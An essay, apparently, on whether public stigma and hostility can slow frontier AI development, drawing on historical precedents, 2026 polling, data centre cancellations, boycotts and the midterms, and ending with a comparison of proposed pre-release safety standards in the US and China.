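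Anti-personnel landmines drew disapproval because they go on maiming civilians for years after a war. A coalition of charities and mostly smaller states won a treaty in 1997 that bans making, stockpiling and using them, and more than 160 countries joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their decision suggests that, even if the stigma was real, giving up mines was fairly easy while they felt safe.

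### Industries with paying customers

Frontier AI is a commercial product, so stigmatised industries may be a more relevant comparison than weapons. Opposition to nuclear power grew in the 1970s and surged after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. But they had begun cancelling orders before the accident, as construction costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast. Stigma probably contributed to stricter safety rules and longer local fights, which raised costs further, so the rise in costs was partly a consequence of stigma. Utilities could also meet demand by burning coal or gas instead. Existing reactors continued to supply about a fifth of American electricity, and France and later China built dozens more.

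Fossil fuel companies had more to lose and more ways to resist. In 2012 the climate group 350.org began asking universities and pension funds to sell their shares in oil, gas and coal companies. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), an Oxford study partly funded by the conservation group WWF-UK, used earlier campaigns to try to forecast the result. The funds that might divest managed about $12 trillion, of which 2–5%, or $240–600 billion, was in fossil fuel shares. Even if all of them sold, the study predicted that other investors would quickly buy the shares. Most funds would probably never sell. In three decades of campaigning against tobacco, only about 80 of more than 1,000 organisations and funds had substantially divested.

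This supports the doubt about Miller's funding chokepoint, that willing buyers will replace unwilling ones. Ansar and colleagues thought bank loans might be easier to block than share purchases, because a few large lenders dominate the loan market. A lab that borrowed heavily to build data centres could likewise be vulnerable to pressure on its lenders.

The study predicted that stigma would do most of its damage through the law. Suppose a share is worth $100 when investors expect business as usual. If they come to see a one-in-five chance that a new law will wipe out the profits, the share is worth about $80, even to a buyer with no moral objection. The threat was realistic because campaigners had won restrictive laws in almost every campaign the study reviewed, from apartheid South Africa to tobacco.

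That fits Tegmark's version of the theory better than Miller's. However, the prospect of regulation sometimes contributed to the stigma. According to the study itself, several American pension funds sold their tobacco shares in the mid-1990s partly because the US Food and Drug Administration had moved towards regulating the industry. When a campaign coincides with a new law, the campaign may have produced the law, or it may have grown because investors expected the law.

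Stigmatised industries also tend to survive. World coal consumption, for example, reached a record in 2024. Ansar and colleagues expected oil companies to slow down but carry on, while a handful of firms, most likely in coal, became scapegoats. In past cases, the scapegoats were often the companies that failed to reinvent themselves rather than the largest ones. If AI follows that pattern, stigma might hit the company with the worst conduct, which need not be the one with the strongest model.

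Miller's critics stressed AI's commercial value. In the forum discussion of the essay, one wrote that pornography, gambling and drugs flourish despite stigma, and expected AI to be worth more than pornography. On this view, only a taboo about as strong as the one on incest would seriously hinder AI development. Miller answered that a few people with cheap equipment can make pornography, while frontier AI needs enormous capital, skilled staff and cloud computing, so there are many more places to apply pressure.

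The reply is right about pornography, but oil companies also need enormous capital, skilled staff and bank loans, and they have kept most of what they need because oil sales pay for it. Customer demand matters too. Few people wanted a cloned child, whereas almost everyone who disapproves of oil companies still uses oil. Many people who dislike AI companies use chatbots at work. They can still vote for regulation, but they will probably find it awkward to shun the engineers who build the chatbots they use.

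### Searching for technologies that nobody built

Famous cases may be misleading. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but overlook technologies that nobody built. Observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, though Maas found many that at least looked promising at the time. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

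Stigma explains only some of these cases. Maas attributes many to cost, doubts about feasibility, or officials fighting one another, and finds that concerns about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure drove the decision in a few. Some of the explanations are open to dispute. For example, Maas suggests that American electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the batteries of the time would have made touring difficult whatever drivers' attitudes.

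Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics seem to have slowed drastically. Her examples include geoengineering, gene drives, research into intelligence and the genetic modification of people. Countries barely pursue genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive and no agreement among them forbids it. Another example is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines, which shows the effect of caution and regulation more than stigma. The list also includes fracking and genetically modified food, both of which the US uses on a huge scale, so a technology she counts as slowed may still be widespread.

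Grace also observes that technologies can stall when nobody is trying to slow them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace takes this to mean that economic forces are weaker than people think, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to resist them. But if penicillin went undeveloped for eleven years when no one objected to it, the absence of some other technology is weak evidence that objections stopped it.

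The opposite danger to the one Maas warns about is that someone looking for restraint will find it. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. Even a perfect version of that list could not show how often stigma works, because it leaves out technologies that people condemned and then accepted. In vitro fertilisation is one example. Religious leaders and some prominent scientists attacked it before the first birth in 1978, and millions of children have since been born through it. To estimate a success rate, a researcher would have to start from every serious attempt to stigmatise a technology and then see what happened, which neither Maas nor Grace set out to do.

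### How frontier AI compares

Some conditions recur where restraint has lasted. It helps if outsiders can see the forbidden act, if few people can do it, if they give up little money by stopping, if a substitute exists, and if everyone can tell when someone has crossed the line. The scores below are rough. For weapons, "modest profit" means that armies would lose little by giving them up.

| | Visible act | Few makers | Modest profit | Substitutes | Clear line |
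|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned or edited babies | Partly | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Mostly | No | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Use of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Landmines | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fossil fuels | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Frontier AI | Release only | Yes | No | Partly | No |

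Of the features that make a technology easier to restrain, the one frontier AI has most clearly is a small number of makers. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. This would make a law easier to enforce, but it seems less important to stigma, since disapproval has held back chemical weapons and gene-edited babies even though neither was limited to a few makers.

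The public can see only part of AI development. It can see a release, but not a training run or what staff do with a model inside the company. People can see a data centre without knowing what its computers are doing. AI research is easier to do privately than work that needs controlled nuclear material or human test subjects. The public learned of He Jiankui's work only after the first two children had been born, even though it required patients, a clinic and two pregnancies.

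The critics are right about profit. Maas notes that past restraint often involved technologies whose development was long and uncertain, with nothing to sell in the meantime. A frontier developer sells each model and uses the money to train the next. Fossil fuels are the closest match in the table, and stigma has achieved the least against them relative to the effort.

Many customers could manage with a substitute for a new frontier model. An office could keep last year's model for help with letters, and a laboratory could use a narrower system built for proteins. But an older model doesn't satisfy a company trying to beat its rivals to superintelligence, or a government that thinks its security depends on having the best model.

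The lack of a clear line may be the easiest problem to fix. Even the smallest nuclear bomb crosses a clear line, but AI improves gradually, and no particular model will obviously be the first superintelligence. Tannenwald points out, however, that people had to create the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, then defend it as engineers designed smaller bombs. Campaigners could do the same for AI with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A regulator could use such a threshold, but it is harder to imagine anyone feeling disgust at a number of arithmetic operations. A stigma would probably need a line that people can picture, such as a system that its makers can't switch off.

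Another difficulty is that the strongest campaigns against poison gas, nuclear weapons and landmines came after gas had been used in the trenches, Hiroshima had been destroyed and mines had left amputees. Cloning was stigmatized before it had any victims, but it had few defenders. Miller expects ordinary harms such as job losses to provoke the anger behind a stigma on AI, and they may. But people who mainly fear extinction need the stigma to form before any such harm occurs.

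Where stigma has worked, it has mostly stopped the last step. Scientists still clone monkeys and edit human embryos, but they don't bring human clones to birth, and governments still build nuclear weapons but don't use them. The equivalent for AI would be a taboo on releasing certain models or using them in certain ways. These precedents give some support to the idea that such a taboo could work, but much less to the hope that stigma alone could keep companies from training the models.

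## Public hostility to AI and what it has slowed

A stigma on AI could draw on plenty of existing disapproval, at least in the United States. Most Americans think the technology is moving too fast, and in 2026 developers cancelled data centre projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars after local opposition. There is much less evidence that hostility has driven away AI companies' investors, staff or customers.

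### How Americans feel about AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. The poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the US, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Seven months earlier, 63% had told Pew Research Center, another polling organisation, that AI was advancing too quickly, even though Pew also let people answer "not sure", which 16% did (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

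Other pollsters have asked more generally whether AI is good or bad. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five such surveys, all of which chose people at random instead of taking volunteers. The table includes four of them and the two polls on speed.

| Poll | Dates (2026) and sample | Subject | Most critical answer | Least critical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
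| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |
| Pew | 17–23 February; 5,119 adults | Speed of AI's advance | 63% too quickly | 2% too slowly |
| Pew | 22–28 June; 3,488 adults | Feelings about more use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Bentley-Gallup | 4–11 May; 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more harm or good | Nearly 40% more harm | 9% more good |
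| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March; 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or good | 55% more harm | 34% more good |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October; 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad | 2% extremely good |

The wording clearly matters, since only 9% took the favourable side when Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, against 34% in Quinnipiac's poll. But critics outnumbered supporters in all five surveys. In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That seems fair, but the question was only about what AI "could potentially" do, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely.

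It is less clear that hostility is still growing. In Pew Research Center's (2026) surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. But the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs has continued to rise, from 64% in 2024 to 71% now. Semafor also reports that the share of Bentley-Gallup respondents who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes.

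Young people's feelings have changed faster. In April 2026, Gallup published a survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, conducted for the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that the share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year, while the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. A Gallup researcher suggested that worse prospects for entry-level workers may explain the anger. Yet according to the Walton Family Foundation (2026), 51% of the same group used AI every week, up four points from the year before.

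None of these pollsters measured stigma on the people who build AI. That would require asking whether people would date an AI researcher, rent a flat to one or take a job at a lab. The closest questions are about trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and in the Bentley-Gallup survey only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly. But people can distrust a company without shunning its engineers, and the Bentley-Gallup question also covers banks and shops that use AI.

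The polls are more informative about Tegmark's version of the theory, which depends on voters supporting a law. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. However, Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. People who want AI controlled might still distrust the agency responsible for controlling it.

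Hostility is also weaker in much of the world. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cites Stanford data showing that the share of people worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

### Data centres

Opponents of AI have had their clearest success against data centres, the buildings where companies train and run models. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts American projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It counted at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reported at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months, the most in any quarter on record. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, but TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that these made up more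 than half of the large projects the group had started tracking in that period.

A delayed project may still go ahead, so cancellations are a better measure of what opponents have stopped. According to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), the research service Heatmap Pro counted at least 25 data center cancellations after local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024. At least 20 more followed in the first quarter of 2026. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of investment in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it since the start of July.

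These totals are rough. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 cancellations due to community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure. Heatmap thinks its figure is probably too low, since developers disclose the cost of only about 60% of projects. But developers also announce projects they never manage to finance, or propose one building at several sites, which would make the totals too high. The counts also depend on someone's judgment of whether neighbours or a shortage of electricity stopped a project. Heatmap and Data Center Watch both sell this kind of information, which gives them some interest in making the opposition look serious.

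Heatmap expects the largest American technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The $260 billion of cancelled projects is about a third of that, but it covers several years of building. Suppose that half of it would have been built over four years and did not simply move elsewhere. The loss would then be about $33 billion a year, or 4% of current spending. If opponents stopped as much every year, the losses would overlap and after four years reach $130 billion a year, or 16% of current spending. These assumptions could easily be wrong, but the effect seems small so far and could become large.

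Whether local opposition slows data centre construction depends partly on how easily developers can build elsewhere. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later. Heatmap's data suggest that developers eventually cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026. Moving to another county is also getting harder. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 a few months later, Fortune (2026) reports, and by summer Hawaii was the only state without one. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes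 state and local governments adopting restrictions before anyone has proposed a project.

The campaigners mostly object to the data centres' effects on electricity bills, water and land, and to new power lines. Many would presumably accept the same data centre in another state. So this is only partly stigma against AI, and hardly at all against the people who build it. Companies can't always calm the neighbours by generating their own power, which TechSpot notes can create additional opposition, especially when the power comes from natural gas.

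Cancelling data centre projects also affects frontier models slowly and indirectly. A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, so projects cancelled in 2026 can hardly have affected the models released that year. If a shortage comes later, each company will have to decide whether to use its chips to serve customers or to train the next model. A company that puts the race first might raise prices or limit customers' usage, and continue training at almost the same speed.

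### Investors

Some financial analysts take the backlash seriously. In the Axios article on the "hate wave", Morgan Stanley analysts describe public pushback as "emerging as a binding constraint", particularly on data centres. Another bank, Jefferies, told clients that the setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors. Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket company that has merged with Elon Musk's AI business, both listed public hostility to AI as a risk in their prospectuses, the documents companies must publish before selling shares to the public.

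Such warnings are weak evidence of damage. A company can be sued for failing to mention a risk that later comes true, so its lawyers list nearly everything that might go wrong. The warnings do show that the companies consider hostility a plausible threat to their business. Executives at several frontier labs had earlier told Axios that they were surprised by how negative public opinion was.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its warning. In November 2026 the company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press, and the share price rose 17% on the first day. It briefly fell below the offer price within a week, then recovered. The shares might have sold for more without the hostility, but Miller predicted that investors would flee a tainted company, and nearly the opposite happened. This fits the prediction in the Oxford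 study of fossil fuel divestment that willing buyers would replace unwilling ones.

If hostility begins to affect funding, it will probably do so through data centres. An investor with no moral objection to AI still loses money when a county refuses permission for a data centre that is already being planned. Jefferies' clients seem to have worried about such losses.

### Engineers and researchers

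There is very little evidence on whether stigma has made it harder for labs to hire. Good evidence would be fewer applications from qualified people, or more people turning down offers for stated moral reasons, but labs don't publish such figures. High pay is a poor measure of stigma. In 2025 Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers like that could compensate people for joining a company with a bad reputation, but competition between companies for a few hundred experts explains them better.

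Most of the evidence on departures concerns moves from one lab to another. The investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's reputation for caution and its rapid growth may both be part of the reason. If its reputation did attract them, these engineers cared about what their employer stood for but still went to work at another frontier lab. SignalFire's data also predate most of the organised opposition of 2026.

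Some people do leave on principle. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the company's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. She objected to a particular deal, which is closer to what the Anthropic employee in Miller's forum discussion recommended than to a rejection of the whole industry. The researcher who left Anthropic that September warned of extinction, but seems to have acted from conviction rather than embarrassment. People who resign because they fear the technology would presumably do so even if the public admired AI companies, so their departures don't show that stigma works.

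The anger among young people could matter more in time, since labs recruit heavily from people in their twenties. But a lab needs only a few thousand of them, so even if 31% of young people are angry about AI, more than enough remain to hire, unless the anger is concentrated among the best computer scientists. Gallup's survey covers a whole generation, so it doesn't show whether it is.

Labs are starting to need fewer engineers for the same work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the model's work instead of writing code themselves.

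In the earlier example of the talent chokepoint, a lab that needed 200 engineers from a pool of 1,000 had to offer another $250,000 if half the pool refused to apply. If AI doubles what each engineer can do, the lab needs only 100. Of the 500 people still willing to apply, 20% would accept the original salary, so the lab could hire all 100 without raising its offer. If AI made each engineer four times as productive, as the median researcher in Anthropic's own poll reported, the lab wouldn't have to raise its offer even if three-quarters of the pool refused.

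This is too generous to the lab in some ways. Its rivals have the same tools, so it may still want 200 engineers to keep up. Writing code is also only part of the work, and Claude led just 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August. As AI takes over routine tasks, the people who choose what to build and check the results become harder to replace. A campaign that persuaded 20 of those people to quit might do more than one that deterred 2,000 recent graduates. But people in these roles also have the most money and status to lose, and many have already thought hard about the dangers and decided to stay.

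A lab that replaces engineers with AI is less vulnerable to social stigma because it has fewer employees to shame. But it needs more chips to run that AI, which makes it more vulnerable to county planning boards that can delay or reject data centers.

### Customers

People who dislike AI have continued to use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question's wording in between. About a quarter used one daily. Adults under 30 are both unusually heavy users of AI and unusually pessimistic about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%, and the share who used it daily at work rose from 15% to 23%.

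Fear and heavy use of AI also appear together across countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about AI's effects. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways, so this doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it. But it suggests that fear alone won't keep customers away. A person may think the world would be better without chatbots and still see no point in being the only one in the office who doesn't use them.

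The best-known attempt to turn disapproval into lost sales is QuitGPT, a campaign that began in early 2026 and urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers first objected to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting President Trump, and to US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic had just refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The organisers soon counted more than 1.5 million participants, but that included people who had only shared the campaign online. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at almost four times the usual rate on the day after the deal.

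Many people who boycotted ChatGPT apparently switched to a competitor. Claude overtook ChatGPT that weekend as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The campaign showed that customers will punish a company for its conduct when switching is easy, which might encourage labs to behave better. But it did little to reduce demand for frontier models, and some of the money OpenAI lost would have helped Anthropic train its next model. A boycott could slow frontier development only if it covered every frontier developer, which would leave its supporters with older models or none.

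### The 2026 midterm elections

The US midterms in November 2026 were the first large test of whether hostility to AI would affect votes. Data centres had influenced elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia the year before, according to Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. In 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

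AI does not seem to have been the reason. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AP-NORC poll taken six weeks earlier helps explain why: 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Voters who are angry about AI but see no difference between the parties will probably choose between them on other issues.

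Still, the elections may have changed what politicians think they can safely do. Transformer found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while groups favouring safety rules did well, and thought strong legislation had become much more likely. This is roughly how Tegmark's version of stigma is supposed to work, since a politician who no longer fears the industry's money has less reason to block a law. But any bill would normally need President Trump's signature, and he has opposed slowing AI down for fear that China would gain an advantage. Voters might also be satisfied with less than Tegmark wants. A law that protected children from chatbots and made data centres pay for their own power would address two of the main complaints without delaying any AI models.

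### Effects on releases

Stigma is not known to have delayed the release of any frontier model. Companies and governments have held some models back, but they cited safety tests, security and export controls. Releases also did not visibly slow as opposition grew. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and had released Mythos 5.2 by November, during the same months that data centre cancellations reached record levels.

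Public hostility could have had a small effect that escaped notice. A company that postponed a model because it feared bad publicity would have good reason to credit its own caution instead, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Public anger may also make executives take a worrying test result more seriously. The cancelled data centres are the most likely cause of a measurable delay, but any such delay would probably affect models due in 2028 or later, and supply chain problems, electricity shortages or ordinary engineering problems could cause the same delay.

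## How a safety standard before release would work

A legally required safety standard could delay a model even if its developers faced no stigma, because releasing the model before it met the standard would be illegal. To write such a law, legislators have to decide which models need permission, which harms count, what evidence the developer must produce, who tests the model, who approves it, whether it can be released when the evidence is unclear, and what happens after release. Most existing rules leave several of these questions open. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British rules, including gaps on acceptable risk, safety evidence before release and the power to stop a model.

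### One model's path to release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes one of the most detailed designs. The design is a form of approval regulation, in which the state requires tests of a product and uses the results to decide whether it may be sold. It adapts the process the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to approve new types of aircraft. The example below takes an imaginary model, Heron, through the proposal's stages, using invented numbers.

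Heron's developer plans a model with 500 billion parameters and wants to train it on 40 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Heron will take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the compute threshold is 10²⁶, as in California's SB 53, Heron needs permission. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

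Regulators like compute thresholds because they can apply them before training starts. But compute measures the scale of training, and a smaller model trained with better methods may be more dangerous than a larger one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but warned that the law's threshold might miss some powerful models.

Before training Heron, the developer applies for a training authorisation. In the application, it describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. *Certified Safe* starts the process before training partly because someone could steal the model, or the company could use it internally, long before anyone asked for permission to sell it.

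While Heron trains, the regulator and the developer draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. Most proposals include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they differ on which other harms the list should cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's legislative proposal leaves that out but covers automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

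Suppose one requirement is that Heron's safeguards must stop at least 99.9% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. After training, specialists make 300 attempts, and the safeguards stop all of them. Safeguards that let through 1% of attempts would still stop all 300 about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with a failure rate close to ten times the 0.1% limit.

Whether Heron can go on sale now depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that Heron meets the standard, it can't sell Heron until the specialists have made about 3,000 attempts without success. If the regulator must show that Heron is dangerous, the developer can sell it now, because no attempt has succeeded so far. A strict standard may therefore achieve little if the regulator has to prove that a model violates it.

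Once Heron has met every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions of legal release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards. The card might let the developer offer Heron on its own servers but not publish the weights. The developer could then fix or withdraw the model if users found a way round the safeguards. It could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, which is presumably why the Commons committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap.

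A gate like this would not necessarily slow the frontier. Suppose the tests add four months between the end of training and release. Heron reaches customers four months late, but if its successor also needs four months of tests, the time between the two releases stays the same. That time grows only if tests take longer for each new model, if the developer needs Heron's revenue to pay for the successor, or if some models fail. *Certified Safe* does not aim to delay releases, and lists keeping the burden on American companies low as one of its main challenges.

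### What the American proposals would stop

Several American proposals resemble a safety standard before release, but many would let a company release a model that had done badly in tests. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill in Kwon and Casper's comparison. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. However, the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model whatever the tests found. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

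Anthropic's proposal, which Amodei set out in a June 2026 essay comparing AI to aviation, limits the tests and the power to block a model to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would also let the government reverse a release. Amodei had earlier favoured transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too soon might have missed them. He thinks the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview have changed that.

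The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), the legislative proposal published with the essay, is more cautious. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for the four risks, publish the results, and issue a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the company's most capable models would then publish a review.

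An agency could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the company or the evaluator found that the models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. It could fine the company, forbid it to deploy more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests that governments could start with a lighter version. Its suggested limits on the agency include forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk and requiring it to go to court.

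The framework doesn't clearly require a company to get permission before each release. The evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report, which might be several months old, and the finding of danger concerns models "as deployed". A new model could therefore reach the public before any outsider had judged it. This differs from aviation, where an airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until it is certified. As written, the framework is closer to a system of audits with penalties, though legislators could change that by requiring the evaluator's review before release.

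*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would treat AI more like nuclear material and dangerous germs. Government agencies and national laboratories would have six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies and review safeguards while models were being developed. This would address internal deployment better than a test at the end of development, because examiners could see how staff used the model. But the proposal doesn't specify whether an examiner could refuse a release. Its requirements for military systems are firmer. Those systems would need independent tests before deployment, and their makers could be liable for knowingly hiding serious risks.

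Proposals also differ over whether the testers should work for the government. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on private verifiers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), a federal official would license the verifiers, and each very large developer would have to hire one to assess whether its precautions reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

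A company that chooses its own verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would have government examiners check compliance with federal standards at first, and bring in accredited private firms only once there were enough of them to resist capture by the companies (ARI, 2026). This order seems safer, provided the government can hire enough people who understand the models.

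Another approach, which Senate negotiators discussed in September, would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would include a power to block models and would override state AI laws. A company could release a model unless the secretary intervened, and would have to provide proof only if asked. The plan's effect would therefore depend on the secretary, who could make it nearly as strict as mandatory approval before release or choose not to use the power.

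### China's registration system

China already requires some AI services to register before launch. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, this includes almost any public chatbot.

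Under the technical standard that followed in February 2024, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank that covers 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

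These pass marks are possible because most of the 31 risks concern the content of an answer. An official can read a reply and judge whether it insults an ethnic group or, in the government's view, undermines the state, but a single reply doesn't reveal whether a model can escape human control. A 10% failure rate may also be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be far too high for instructions to make a nerve agent. China's system shows that a government can require permission for hundreds of AI services without shutting down the industry, but it is little help in deciding whether a much more powerful model is safe.

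The system also applies only to services offered to the public, so a company can develop a model and use it internally without registering. It enforces political censorship as well as ordinary consumer protection, which shows that a government can use a requirement before release to control whatever it wants.

The table compares China's system with the American designs on the points that matter most for delay.

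| Design | What it covers | Who checks | Could a model that fails still go on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Models above a large compute threshold | The regulator | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | Yes, if the developer took part in the tests |
| Anthropic's framework | Models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with high AI revenue or spending | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Probably, though an agency or court could then act |
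| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The most advanced models, by hazard level | Federal examiners inside the company | Unspecified |
| China's registration system | Public services that could influence opinion | Assessors, then the internet regulator | No |

### Laws that require disclosure

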